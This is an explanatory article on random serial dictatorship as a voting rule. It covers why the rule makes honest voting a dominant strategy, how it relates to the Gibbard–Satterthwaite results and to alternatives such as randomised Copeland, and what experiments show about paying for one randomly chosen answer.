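# Random serial dictatorship as a voting rule: why it rewards honest votes, what it costs, and how people respond to it

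## What is random serial dictatorship?

Random serial dictatorship (RSD) is a rule for turning the preferences of several people into one decision. The organiser puts the voters in random order. The first voter keeps the options they like best and strikes out the rest. If more than one option remains, the next voter narrows the list in the same way, and so on down the order. When every voter has a single favourite, the first voter decides alone, so the rule is equivalent to drawing one ballot at random. Economists and political theorists are interested in RSD mainly because a voter who cares only about the outcome can never gain by voting dishonestly.

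Under most familiar voting rules, people can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. A supporter of a small party may vote for a larger one to keep out a third, and if enough people do this, the count no longer records what voters want. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) defined strategic voting as getting an outcome one prefers by misrepresenting one's preferences, and proved that no significant voting system without an element of chance can prevent it.

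Zeckhauser (1973), in *Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto Optimality*, compared voters with shoppers. A buyer in a competitive market has no reason to disguise what they want, and neither does a voter choosing between two candidates under majority rule. With three candidates, a voter who ranks them A, B, C may vote for B if they think A has no hope. That ballot looks the same as one from a voter whose favourite is B, so the organiser, who set out to collect only first choices, cannot rely on having collected them.

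### Nine workers choose a bonus

Suppose nine workers must choose how their employer will pay out a bonus. A piece rate (P) pays for each task completed, a flat bonus (F) pays everyone the same, and a top prize (T) gives the whole sum to the best performer. Their preferences are as follows.

| Workers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | P | F | T |
| 3 | T | F | P |
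| 2 | F | P | T |

Under plurality rule, each worker names one scheme, and the scheme with the most votes wins. If everyone votes honestly, P wins with four votes to three for T and two for F. The three workers who favor T rank P last. If all three vote for F instead, F wins by five votes to four, and they get their second choice.

To do this, they need to agree on how to vote or guess well how the others will vote. If one of them moves to F, the piece rate still wins, with four votes to three for F and two for T. If two move, P and F tie at four votes each. The third worker can then break the tie by voting for F, or leave it in place by voting honestly for T. So each of the three has to predict how the other two will vote to know how best to vote. Game theorists call a strategy dominant if it does at least as well as any other, whatever others do. Honest voting is not a dominant strategy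 under plurality rule.

Tactical voting also misleads anyone who reads the count afterwards. An employer who saw five votes for F, four for P and none for T would conclude that nobody wanted a top prize, although a third of the workers liked it best.

### Drawing a voter

Theorists use the term "voting rule" broadly, for any procedure that turns ballots into a decision. If the procedure involves chance, the ballots determine a lottery, which assigns each option a probability of being carried out. Gibbard (1977) built his analysis on this idea in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*. Plurality rule fits it too, because it gives one option a probability of one and the rest zero unless there is a tie.

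Chance already has a place in voting. *Rolling the Dice* (Brandt, 2017), a survey of voting rules that use lotteries, gives the example of two voters who want different things. Any rule that picks a winner without using chance must favour one of the voters or one of the options, so ordinary elections draw lots to break ties. Ancient Athens chose many of its officials by lot.

Under random dictatorship the organiser draws one voter, each with equal probability, and carries out that voter's favourite option. Zeckhauser described a mechanical version in which voters write a name on a ballot, the ballots go into a revolving drum, and the name on the ballot that comes out wins. The chances are the same if the organiser draws a voter first and then asks for a choice. If k out of m voters name an option, it wins with probability k/m. The piece rate, P, therefore wins with probability 4/9 because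 it has four supporters, while the top prize has probability 3/9 and the flat bonus 2/9.

Suppose the three supporters of the top prize misreport as before and write F. The chance of F rises to 5/9 and the chance of T falls to zero, while P stays at 4/9. They have moved their share of the probability from their favorite scheme to one they like less, without reducing the chance of P, the scheme they wanted to stop. The general proof that honesty is a dominant strategy builds on this observation. Theorists call a rule strategyproof when honest reporting is a dominant strategy for every voter.

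In voting theory, a "dictator" is a person whose favourite always wins, however everyone else votes. Random dictatorship has no such person before the draw, because each of the n voters has the same chance, 1/n, of casting the vote that settles the outcome.

Random dictatorship is incomplete as it stands, because the voter whose name comes up may like two options equally well. Random serial dictatorship fills the gap by bringing in further voters. A worker who liked P and F equally, for instance, would strike out only T and leave the choice between the other two to the next worker in the order. Aziz, Brandt and Brill (2013), in *The Computational Complexity of Random Serial Dictatorship*, define the rule in steps:

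1. Choose an order of the n voters at random, with all n! possible orders equally likely.
2. Start with the full set of options.
3. Let each voter in turn reduce the set to those they like best among the options still in it.
4. Carry out the option that remains after the last voter.

Two options can both survive to the end only if every voter is indifferent between them, in which case a coin toss can decide. An option's probability of winning is the number of voter orders that lead to it, divided by n!. The nine workers can be ordered in 362,880 ways. None of them has a tie for first place, so P wins in every order that begins with one of its four supporters. There are 4 × 40,320 = 161,280 such orders, so P's probability is again 4/9. When no voter has a tie for first place, RSD gives the same result as random dictatorship.

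If the order is fixed in advance, the procedure is a plain serial dictatorship. Gibbard described one with a permanent dictator and a "prime henchman" who chooses whenever the dictator has more than one favourite. Serial dictatorship with a fixed order is also strategyproof. Randomizing the order adds equal treatment of the voters.

### Voting and the assignment problem

Most of what economists have written about RSD concerns assigning items rather than voting. In an assignment problem, an organiser must give each person one item, such as a dormitory room, and each person cares only about the item they get. Under RSD, the organiser puts the people in a random order. The first person takes their favourite room, the next takes their favourite of the rooms left, and so on. Some economists call this random priority.

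Aziz and colleagues show that assigning rooms this way uses the same rule that chose a bonus scheme. The assignment problem is a special case of voting, in which each option is a complete allocation of rooms to people and everybody is indifferent among a very large number of them. With nine people and nine rooms, there are 362,880 options. The first person in the order wants a particular room and does not mind who gets the others, so they keep all 40,320 allocations that give them that room. The next person cuts these down to 5,040, and the process continues until one allocation is left.

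So if RSD is strategyproof for voters who are indifferent between some options, it is also strategyproof for people picking rooms. But findings about how people behave when picking things for themselves may not carry over to voting. A student who comes fifth in a room draw still picks a room, and their second or third choice may well be the one that counts. A worker who comes fifth in the bonus vote has no influence once the first worker has named a favourite, and the result applies to all nine. When participants in an experiment rank prizes for themselves, each ranking has a good chance of mattering, and nobody has to think about what would be best for the group. Such an experiment can show whether people understand that honesty is in their interest, but it is weaker evidence about how they would vote on something they share.

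### Taking a decision and finding out what people want

The nine workers might use the rule to make a decision if they prefer a random draw to a vote count that rewards whoever best guesses how the others will vote. They would then have to ask whether they can accept a 2/9 chance of a scheme that only two of them put first.

A researcher may instead use the same draw to elicit preferences, because it gives the voters' answers consequences. Only one ballot takes effect, but nobody knows in advance which one, so all nine workers have the same reason to answer honestly and the researcher can study all nine answers. The researcher is interested in the count of four, three and two, and it hardly matters which scheme wins.

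Peng, Naecker and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical*, planned a study at Google of what people who label data for machine learning regard as fair pay. In it, 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, would transcribe lines of handwriting for a base payment and then choose between pairs of bonus schemes. Half the workers would vote hypothetically. The other half would learn that the organisers would carry out one of their votes, chosen at random. Peng and colleagues call this the random serial dictatorship model, although drawing one vote with no ties to break is plain random dictatorship. The paper presents only a design, without results, so it illustrates the use of the rule but doesn't show that the rule works.

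The choice between pairs avoids a limitation of random dictatorship, which, as Zeckhauser noted, gathers no information about voters' preferences below their first choice. The nine ballots would not show that five of the workers prefer F to P. To learn that, a researcher must ask separately and give the answer some chance of counting.

The two purposes can't be combined by collecting honest ballots under the draw and then carrying out whichever scheme has the most votes, if the voters expect this. Once the workers know that the vote count will decide the outcome, the three supporters of the top prize have the same reason to vote for F as they had under plurality rule.

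### Where the rule came from

The formal study of voting with lotteries goes back to Zeckhauser (1969), who asked in *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives* what would happen if a group could vote for a lottery as well as for a definite option. His example was a club of 101 members choosing one entertainment for everybody. Fifty members are football fanatics, fifty love ballet, and one prefers musical comedy. Both large groups like the musical only slightly more than the other group's favourite, but it wins because it beats either rival by 51 votes to 50. A 50–50 lottery between football and ballet would beat the musical by 100 votes to one.

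The lottery can also lose a majority vote, so Zeckhauser did not conclude that the club should adopt it. If the lover of musicals prefers ballet to football, then ballet beats the lottery by 51 to 50, the musical beats ballet, and the lottery beats the musical, so majority voting produces a cycle. Zeckhauser also did not suggest drawing a member at random to decide. That method would have given football and ballet a 50/101 chance each, which is very close to the lottery that all but one of the members preferred to the musical.

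The draw appeared in 1973, when Zeckhauser proposed using a revolving drum and Gibbard discussed a similar scheme in his article on manipulation. Zeckhauser's main concern in his paper was getting voters to mark their ballots honestly. In 1977, Gibbard showed that few rules that use chance are strategyproof. With three or more options, the only strategyproof rules that never pick an option when every voter prefers the same alternative are those that choose a dictator at random. He took this as bad news and listed the ballot in a hat among his "unattractive" examples. Brandt thinks the result is much more positive than the theorems about rules without chance, because a draw that gives every voter the same chance of being chosen has a good claim to fairness, unlike a fixed dictatorship.

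Work on dividing up items began separately. Manea's *Asymptotic ordinal inefficiency of random serial dictatorship* (2009) traces the problem of allocating houses to a 1979 paper by Aanund Hylland and Zeckhauser. The best-known study of RSD in this setting is *Random Serial Dictatorship and the Core from Random Endowments*, by Abdulkadiroglu and Sonmez (1998). They proved that picking in random order gives the same probabilities as handing out the houses at random and then letting the owners trade until no group could do better by swapping among themselves.

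By then the rule was already in practical use. *The university student housing lottery in the USA* repeats the 1998 paper's list of universities that allocated housing by lottery: Stanford, Michigan and Rochester for graduate students, and Carnegie Mellon for undergraduates. Chen and Sonmez (2002) reported that many American universities ran a variant with "squatting rights", under which students who already had a room could keep it or enter the draw. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, in *Ordinal Efficiency and Dominated Sets of Assignments*, add public housing, offices and parking spaces to the things organisers have to allocate this way, and Manea mentions a round of school placement in New York City. These are all assignment problems, so they are good evidence that institutions find RSD workable for handing out rooms and places, but very little evidence that a group would accept it for a decision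 that binds all its members.

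## Why can a voter never gain by misreporting?

Four of the nine workers rank the piece rate (P) first, the flat bonus (F) second and the top prize (T) third. One of these four has yet to vote. The other eight workers have filled in their ballots, and this worker may or may not know what they wrote. Each of the nine has a single favourite, so the organiser only has to draw one ballot and implement its first choice. The remaining worker should write P, which can be proved by checking each possible draw.

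1. Suppose the organiser draws someone else. The outcome is then whatever that person wrote, and the worker's own ballot makes no difference.
2. Suppose the organiser draws this worker. The outcome is then whatever the worker wrote. Writing P brings about P, which the worker likes best, and any other ballot brings about something worse.
3. The worker's ballot has no effect on which of these happens. The worker's chance in the draw is 1/9 whatever the ballot contains.

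Writing P therefore does as well as any other ballot in eight of the nine draws, and better in the ninth. This holds whatever the other eight wrote, so honesty is a dominant strategy. The same argument works for any number of voters and options, as long as each voter has a single favourite. Tied favourites require a longer argument. The proof covers only one voter changing one ballot, so it does not rule out that several voters could all gain by changing their ballots together.

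### What a false vote costs

Suppose the worker values P at 1, F at 0.8 and T at 0, and judges a lottery by its expected utility, the average of these values weighted by their probabilities. If everyone else votes honestly, the worker has these choices.

| The worker writes | Chance of P | Chance of F | Chance of T | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4/9 | 2/9 | 3/9 | 0.622 |
| F | 3/9 | 3/9 | 3/9 | 0.600 |
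| T | 3/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 0.511 |

Writing F instead of P moves 1/9 of the probability from the voter's first choice to their second, so the voter loses 0.2/9, or about 0.022. In general, a voter who names their second choice loses (u1 − u2)/n, where u1 and u2 are the values of the top two options and n is the number of voters. Zeckhauser derived this in 1973.

The chance of T is 3/9 whether the worker writes P or F, which Zeckhauser considered essential. Suppose a different rule also moved 0.03 of probability from T to F when the worker voted for F. The worker would gain 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.024 from that shift, slightly more than the 0.022 lost by abandoning P, and so would do better to write F. Plurality rule creates much the same incentive to misreport.

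The loss from a false vote is always positive, but it can be very small. With 900 workers instead of nine, it would be about 0.0002, so a worker with even a weak outside reason to write F might well do so.

### Why expected utility is not needed

Although the formula weights values by probabilities, the proof only requires the worker to know that P is better than F in the one draw where the ballot matters. So a worker who hates risk, or who cannot say how much better P is, also has no reason to misreport.

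Gibbard built this into his definition of strategyproofness, which requires that a voter cannot gain by misreporting under any utility scale that gives higher numbers to the options the voter ranks higher. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, use an equivalent test that involves only probabilities. One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every option, it gives at least as high a chance of that option or something better. In the table, the worker's honest vote, P, gives a 4/9 chance of P, against 3/9 for writing F. Both votes give a 6/9 chance of F or better, so the honest lottery dominates.

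This test cannot rank every pair of lotteries. Brandl and colleagues give the example of a voter who prefers a to b and b to c. For this voter, a lottery with a 2/3 chance of a and a 1/3 chance of c dominates one that gives each option a 1/3 chance. But neither the first lottery nor a guaranteed b dominates the other. A cautious voter might choose b, while a bolder one might choose the lottery.

These gaps leave two ways to define strategyproofness, as *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) explains. The weaker definition requires only that no false ballot lead to a lottery that dominates the honest one, so some voters might still gain by lying, depending on their attitude to risk. The stronger definition requires the honest lottery to dominate or equal the lottery from any false ballot. Brandl and colleagues note that RSD meets the stronger definition.

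Voters therefore only need to avoid choosing a gamble that another gamble dominates. *Incentives in Experiments* (Healy, Azrieli and Chambers, 2018) calls this condition monotonicity. It is a much weaker requirement than expected utility, although the difference is smaller when the options are themselves gambles.

### Where the proof can fail

The proof assumes that voters care only about which option the organiser carries out. Suppose one of the P supporters would like all three schemes to have the same chance. Honest ballots give P 4/9, F 2/9 and the third scheme 3/9. By writing F, this worker can make it 3/9 each, and so has a good reason to misreport. *How noise shapes social choice* (2024) supports the idea that some people have such tastes, citing several experiments in which one person set the odds that others would win and often chose equal odds over guaranteeing that one of them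 won. Those people controlled all of the odds, while a worker among nine controls a ninth, so we can't infer from the experiments how often the taste would change a vote. A voter may also get satisfaction from voting a certain way, whatever the outcome.

The draw must also be independent of the ballots, and voters must believe that it is. Suppose the workers suspect that their manager will put back any ballot naming P and draw again. If the P supporter votes honestly, only the three ballots for T and two for F count, so F has a 2/5 chance. If the P supporter writes F instead, F and T have three ballots each, which raises F's chance to 1/2 and the worker's expected utility from 0.32 to 0.40. The suspicion therefore gives the worker a reason to misreport, even if the manager is honest.

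Honesty is still a dominant strategy when workers have unequal chances, because no one can change their chance by changing their ballot. An organiser could, for example, give senior workers twice the chance of junior ones. A worker who believes they have no chance at all neither gains nor loses by voting honestly.

Votes can also have later consequences. Suppose the manager reads the ballots and thinks less of anyone who asks for a piece rate. The worker suffers this harm whichever ballot the organiser draws, but has only a one-in-nine chance of benefiting from writing P. Any harm worth more than 0.022 on the worker's scale therefore makes F the better vote. With 90 workers, the threshold would be a tenth of that.

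The consequence may also fall on other people. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, ran an experiment in which participants divided money with someone else, and their choices trained an algorithm whose decisions affected later participants. A participant might therefore divide the money the way they wanted the algorithm to learn. Although the experiment did not involve voting, an organiser who used ballots to set future policy would create the same kind of incentive.

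Finally, voters must respect dominance, a condition that some models of choice under risk allow people to break. Healy and colleagues mention in *Incentives in experiments with objective lotteries* (2019) that Tversky and Kahneman revised prospect theory, their model of how people treat risk, because the original version violated monotonicity. In the original model, people could give small probabilities too much weight, and they weighted each outcome's probability separately.

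For example, suppose that three of the other workers name P and five name T. Our worker treats a chance of 1/9 as if it were 0.20, 3/9 as if it were 0.34, and 4/9 as if it were 0.39. Writing P gives a 4/9 chance of P, which feels worth 0.39. Writing F gives a 3/9 chance of P and a 1/9 chance of F, which together feel worth 0.34 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.50. The worker writes F because the two separate chances seem larger than the single 4/9 chance, even though writing F doesn't lead to a better outcome in any draw.

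### Asking several questions

An organiser who wants to know more than each voter's favourite can ask several questions and then draw one voter and one question. The nine workers might each choose between P and F, between F and T, and between P and T, giving 27 answers. Each answer has a 1/27 chance of deciding the outcome and otherwise has no effect, so the proof still applies. Our worker would lose 0.2/27, or about 0.007, on average by claiming to prefer F to P.

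The questions need not concern the same decision. Zeckhauser imagined a town flipping a coin to decide if its vote would choose a mayor or settle whether to build a high school. But the organiser should fix the questions in advance. If workers who said they preferred F then got a further question with more money at stake, some would claim to prefer F just to reach that question.

Experimenters face the same problem when one participant makes many choices. They want each choice to reveal what the participant would pick if it were the only choice. Healy and colleagues proved that if the experimenter can assume nothing about participants except monotonicity, paying for one randomly selected choice is essentially the only payment method that achieves this.

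A participant's answers form a gamble in which a random draw determines which answer pays. If the participant replaces one answer with something they like better, the gamble improves in one case and stays the same in all the others. Monotonicity then implies that they prefer the new gamble. Participants therefore do best by answering every question honestly.

Paying for every choice can fail to reward honest answers because some things are worth more together. Suppose a participant chooses between an apple and a left shoe, and then between a banana and a right shoe. They may prefer the fruit each time, since a single shoe is useless. If the experimenter hands over both choices, they may ask for the shoes to get a pair. If they will receive only one, they can't get a pair and should ask for the fruit. Healy and colleagues showed that paying for everything is also justified under a condition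 they call "no complementarities at the top", which roughly means that no other combination is better than a person's favourites from each question.

When the odds are known, as with dice and coins, other payment methods can also work. But *Incentives in experiments with objective lotteries* proves that none of them is widely applicable, so paying for one random choice is still the only general solution.

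The sufficiency argument also applies to voting, because drawing a voter as well as a question only adds cases in which a voter's answer has no effect.

### When options are gambles

For the workers, the top prize is a gamble, because none of them knows who will perform best. This makes monotonicity a stronger condition. If a person reduces a chance of a chance to a single chance by multiplying the probabilities, then monotonicity implies expected utility.

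Suppose someone prefers $5 for certain to an 80% chance of $7, but prefers a 20% chance of $7 to a 25% chance of $5. Many people find both preferences natural, although together they violate expected utility. Now suppose this person is asked the first question, but the answer has only a one in four chance of counting, and they get nothing if it doesn't count. If they multiply the probabilities, they are choosing between a 25% chance of $5 and a 20% chance of $7, so they pick the chance of $7, although they would take the $5 if the answer were sure to count. If they instead imagine that the question has already been drawn, they will answer honestly. Calford and Chakraborty (2025), in *Validated RIS*, trace this problem to theoretical work from the 1980s.

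### Balancing and hedging

When people answer several questions, they can also split their votes between the options. Suppose workers vote on whether team A or team B should get an extra day off in June, and again for July. The organiser will carry out one answer from one worker, both picked at random. Someone who slightly prefers team A in both months might still dislike shutting out team B, so they vote for A in June and B in July to give each team the same chance if their name comes up. This violates monotonicity, because voting for A in July would have given a result they like better if that answer were picked and changed nothing otherwise. A researcher might conclude that the worker had no preference between the teams, or that their preference depended on the month.

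People can also misreport to protect themselves against unknown odds. Suppose a worker answers two questions, and the organiser draws one at random and pays according to that answer. The first offers a choice between $10 if sales rise and a coin toss for $9. The second offers $10 if sales do not rise, or a coin toss for $9. Nobody knows how likely sales are to rise. A worker with ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds, might choose the coin toss if either question were the only one. But if the worker bets on sales in both questions, exactly one bet will win, so the random draw gives a one in two chance of $10. That is better than a one in two chance of $9, so the worker has a reason to answer both questions dishonestly.

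Some people do appear to hedge like this. In *Randomize at your own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022) estimated that about half of their ambiguity-averse participants combined their choices into a single problem, while the other half treated each choice separately. Their experiment did not involve voting, but a voter could hedge in the same way, because both answers matter only if the organiser draws that voter, and the hedge works within that case.

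Calford and Chakraborty tested more broadly whether paying people for one randomly selected choice changes what they choose. In an online experiment, they gave 1,003 people 24 choices, each with a 1/48 chance of determining their payment, and then repeated one of four questions. About half of the participants learned beforehand that only this last answer would count. Random selection made no detectable difference to the answers to two of the questions. On one, 82% preferred $5 for certain to an 80% chance of $7 when the question was one of many, compared with 84% when it was sure to count.

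The other two questions did show a difference. In one, people chose between a 25% chance of $5 and a 20% chance of $7. Under random selection 56% took the safer option, compared with 75% when the choice was sure to count. The last question asked which of two pictures contained more black dots, with $6 for a correct answer and $1 for a wrong one. Only 61% answered correctly under random selection, compared with 84% when the answer was sure to count, and the median time spent rose from 20 seconds to 57. Hedging can't explain this gap, because everyone would rather have had the $6; people took less care when their answer probably wouldn't matter.

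Earlier studies disagree about whether random selection distorts choices, though Calford and Chakraborty point out that most had smaller samples. All of these studies concern people choosing for themselves, so they are little evidence of whether voters would try to balance outcomes within a group. The result on effort seems more likely to apply to voters. If a worker answers three questions in a group of nine, each answer has a 1/27 chance of deciding the outcome. That is not much higher than the 1/48 chance in the experiment, so the worker might give each answer similarly little thought.

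## Which other voting rules make honesty the best strategy?

If a voting rule leaves nothing to chance and three or more options can win, honesty is a dominant strategy only if one voter always gets their way. Gibbard proved this in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in a 1975 paper, so economists call it the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It applies to any rule that asks voters to rank the options and then picks a single winner without using chance. Every such rule has at least one of these features:

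- Some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting.
- One voter is a dictator, who always gets their favourite among the options that can win.
- No more than two options can ever win.

The theorem covers rules that look very different from plurality, such as the Borda count. With three options, the Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. The nine workers would give F 11 points, P 10 and T 6, so F would win. But a worker who ranks P first and F second can put F last instead, which lowers F to 10 points and ties it with P.

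The theorem assumes a single winner, so ties are a problem for it. Gibbard argued that nobody can tell whether a rule gives voters a reason to be dishonest without knowing how it breaks ties. If ties are broken by a coin toss, a complete theory must also cover lotteries.

### Rules that use chance

Gibbard supplied that theory in 1977, using two simple types of rule. A rule is unilateral if only one particular voter's ballot can affect the outcome, as in a dictatorship. A rule is duple if only two particular options can ever win. A majority vote between P and F is duple, even if the ballots also rank T.

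Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple rules. This means the organiser could get the same lottery by picking one of these rules at random, with probabilities that do not depend on the ballots, and applying it. Random dictatorship is a mixture of nine unilateral rules, one for each worker. The theorem assumes that voters rank the options without ties, and it can fail when they report ties.

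The proof starts with a worker swapping two adjacent options in their ranking. Under a strategyproof rule, the swap can only move probability between those two options, and it can't reduce the chance of the one that moves up. If swapping P and F also took probability away from T, a worker who ranks P first but likes F almost as much would gain by making the swap. If the swap added probability to T, a worker who really ranks F first and P a close second would gain by making the opposite swap.

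Gibbard then showed that the amount of probability a swap moves is the sum of two quantities. The first depends only on the ballot of the voter who makes the swap and produces the unilateral rules in the mixture. The second depends only on how each voter ranks the two swapped options against each other and produces the duple rules.

The theorem for rules without chance follows from this. If a rule never uses chance, all the simple rules in its mixture must pick the same winner for any given set of ballots, so the rule itself must be unilateral or duple.

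### Why efficiency leaves only random dictatorship

A rule is ex post efficient if it never chooses an option when another is better for someone and worse for no one. With three or more options, the only rules that are both strategyproof and ex post efficient are random dictatorships, in which each voter has a fixed chance of being the one who decides. Gibbard credits this result to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein, and it follows from the main theorem in two steps.

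1. Suppose the mixture contains a duple rule that always picks P or F. If all nine workers rank T first, an efficient rule must carry out T, but this part of the mixture would still carry out P or F. So the mixture can't contain a duple rule.
2. Now take a unilateral rule in the mixture, which depends only on one worker's ballot. If all nine workers rank P first, it must carry out P. The other eight ballots have no effect on it, so it must carry out P whenever this one worker ranks P first. The same goes for F and T, so this worker is the dictator in this part of the mixture.

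The first step needs a third option, so the result doesn't apply to a choice between two. Both steps require only unanimity, a weaker condition than efficiency, which says that an option wins for certain when everybody ranks it first. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) states the theorem in this form and extends it to rules whose lottery picks a set of options instead of a single one.

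So far, voters may have unequal chances of being picked. If the rule must also treat voters equally, the lottery can't change when two workers exchange ballots. Their chances must therefore be equal, so each of the n voters has a 1/n chance. This is the only rule that ensures honesty, efficiency and equal treatment for every possible set of strict rankings.

Gibbard showed that if we also require a stronger kind of efficiency, where no other lottery is better for every voter, the only rule that still makes honesty the best strategy is a permanent dictatorship.

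Using chance sparingly, for example only to break ties, doesn't help much. Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, proved that any such rule that meets a unanimity condition is either manipulable or dictatorial. Weakening the honesty requirement doesn't help much either. Leung, Lui and Pass (2015), in *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs*, studied rules under which honesty is best for any voter who thinks everyone else's rankings are independent draws from the same distribution. They found that if such a rule treats voters equally and comes within a small error of meeting a very weak unanimity condition, it must be close to random dictatorship, and the distance shrinks in proportion to the error.

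### Drawing two options instead of a voter

The main alternative to random dictatorship is to draw options at random instead of a voter. The organiser collects everybody's ranking, draws two options, and carries out the one that more voters prefer. A false ranking changes the result only if it reverses the two drawn options and decides the vote between them, in which case the voter gets the one they like less. Zeckhauser wrote in 1973 that only variants of random dictatorship would elicit honest rankings, and Gibbard later pointed out that this rule is a counterexample, at least on the natural reading of "variants".

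Among the nine workers, F beats P by five votes to four, and F and P each beat T by six to three. Each pair has a 1/3 chance of being drawn, so F wins with probability 2/3, P wins with probability 1/3, and T never wins. F is the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, but random dictatorship gives it only a 2/9 chance of winning.

Suppose all nine workers rank P first, F second and T third. The draw still pairs F with T a third of the time, and F wins even though every worker prefers P. Random dictatorship would always choose P.

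*Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (Brandt, Lederer and Romen, 2023) calls this rule randomised Copeland. An option's Copeland score is the number of head-to-head votes it wins, with half a point for a tie, and its chance of being chosen is proportional to that score. A Condorcet winner wins whenever it is one of the two options drawn, which happens with probability 2/m when there are m options. With ten options that is only 1/5, even if every voter ranks it first.

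Brandt and colleagues proved that, with at least three voters and m options, no strategyproof rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner more than a 2/m chance of being chosen. Randomised Copeland is the only strategyproof rule that reaches this limit while treating all voters alike and all options alike.

They also give a short example of why a strategyproof rule can't always choose the Condorcet winner when there is one. Suppose three workers have the rankings P-T-F, F-T-P and T-P-F. T is the Condorcet winner, so the rule would choose it. If the first worker writes P-F-T instead, the majorities form a cycle: P beats F, F beats T and T beats P. If the rule then gives P any chance, the first worker gains by lying, as long as they like P enough. If it gives P no chance, it must give some to F or T, and one of the other workers could gain from a similar lie in a similar situation.

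The organiser can also draw two options and then draw a single voter to choose between them. The researcher who asked the nine workers three pairwise questions and drew one of the 27 answers was using this rule. Brandt and colleagues call it randomised Borda, because each option's chance is proportional to its Borda points. Under the ordinary Borda count, a P supporter has a reason to put F last, because a single point can decide who wins. Under the randomised version, the same lie moves 1/27 of the probability from F to T, the option that worker likes least.

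The table compares these rules when everyone votes honestly. Its last row is another of Gibbard's examples, in which a coin toss decides whether to draw a voter or to draw two options and hold a majority vote between them.

| Rule | P | F | T | Chance of F if all nine rank P, F, T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 4/9 | 2/9 | 3/9 | 0 |
| Randomised Borda | 10/27 | 11/27 | 6/27 | 1/3 |
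| Randomised Copeland | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Coin toss between random dictatorship and randomised Copeland | 7/18 | 8/18 | 3/18 | 1/6 |

The last column matters more to a group that has to live with the result than to a researcher who mainly wants the answers.

### Accepting a little inefficiency

Brandt and colleagues showed that an organiser gains very little choice of strategyproof rules by tolerating a tiny chance of choosing an option that everybody likes less than some other option. If a strategyproof rule never gives such an option more than a (1 − ε)/m chance, where m is the number of options and is at least three, the rule must be a mixture in which some random dictatorship has a weight of at least ε. With three options and a limit of 1%, ε is 0.97, so the organiser would have to use random dictatorship at least 97% of the time.

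Rules that contain no random dictatorship are at the other extreme. By this measure, they do no better than picking an option at random without looking at the ballots, and they can do worse. With four options, randomised Copeland can give an option that every voter ranks second a 1/3 chance, compared with 1/4 under a random pick, because that option wins two of the six possible pairs.

This measure is rather harsh on randomised Copeland because it considers only one inferior option at a time. When all nine workers rank P, F, T, a blind draw picks something worse than P two-thirds of the time, while randomised Copeland does so one-third of the time. But the finding about small tolerances doesn't depend on this comparison, and it seems to show that Gibbard's result doesn't depend on an unreasonably strict definition of efficiency.

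With m ≥ 4 options and at least five voters, a strategyproof rule that guarantees a Condorcet winner a chance of α must sometimes give a chance of at least α(m − 2)/(m − 1) to an option that every voter ranks below the same other option. Among strategyproof rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike, only mixtures of random dictatorship and randomised Copeland never exceed that minimum. With four options, for example, choosing between the two rules by a fair coin toss guarantees a Condorcet winner a chance of 1/4 and can give such an inferior option a chance of up to 1/6.

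The formula doesn't apply to the nine workers, who have only three options. With three options, at least one voter always ranks the Condorcet winner first, so random dictatorship already gives it some chance of winning.

### Asking how much voters care

Rankings don't record how strongly people feel. A P supporter who rates F at 0.8 hands in the same ballot as one who rates it at 0.1. Ballots that record utilities would show the difference, but a strategyproof rule that satisfies unanimity can't use it to find a compromise. In an unpublished paper from 1980, Aanund Hylland proved that with three or more options, and voters who each have a single favourite, any such rule is still a random dictatorship.

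But voters can gain by exaggerating their ratings. If the scheme with the highest total rating wins, a P supporter whose honest rating of F is 0.8 can help P by rating F at zero. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. Honesty need only be best on average when everyone else is honest, but there must be no other way of deciding that would give every voter a higher expected utility. Without payments, only dictatorship meets both conditions.

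Hylland's theorem relies on allowing voters whose top two options are almost equally good. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) showed that another rule can make honesty the best strategy when such voters are excluded. In its example, two voters rate three options from 0 to 1, and different ratings must differ by at least some minimum gap. When the voters have different favourites, each favourite gets a 1/2 chance unless both voters rank the third option second and rate it at 0.5 or more. In that case, the third option gets a small probability and the two favourites split the rest equally.

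The compromise can have a probability of at most η/(1 + η), where η is the gap. This is 1/5 when the gap is 1/4 and 1/9 when it is 1/8. If the probability were higher, a voter could gain by pretending that their second choice was their favourite. Their real favourite would then become the compromise and take some probability from the option they like least. The gap has to be large enough that voters don't gain by doing this.

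So there may be a little room for compromise if people can't perceive very small differences in how much they like things. As the smallest difference they can perceive shrinks to zero, so does the probability of choosing the compromise. Dutta and colleagues proved more generally that honest, unanimous rules approach random dictatorship whenever they converge. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, also requires honesty only from voters with certain utilities. One of the paper's impossibility results again concerns voters whose first and second choices are close in value compared with their second and third.

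Dutta and colleagues also offered a shorter proof of Hylland's theorem, but it had a gap. In a 2008 erratum, they credited John Hegeman with spotting the gap and said they could repair the proof only by adding assumptions. The gap doesn't affect Hylland's own proof. In *The structure of decision schemes with cardinal preferences*, Nandeibam (2013) proved a related result that allows for ties. Under a strategyproof and unanimous rule, each voter has some chance of being a "weak dictator", meaning that the outcome is always one of that voter's top-rated options.

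### Restricting the problem

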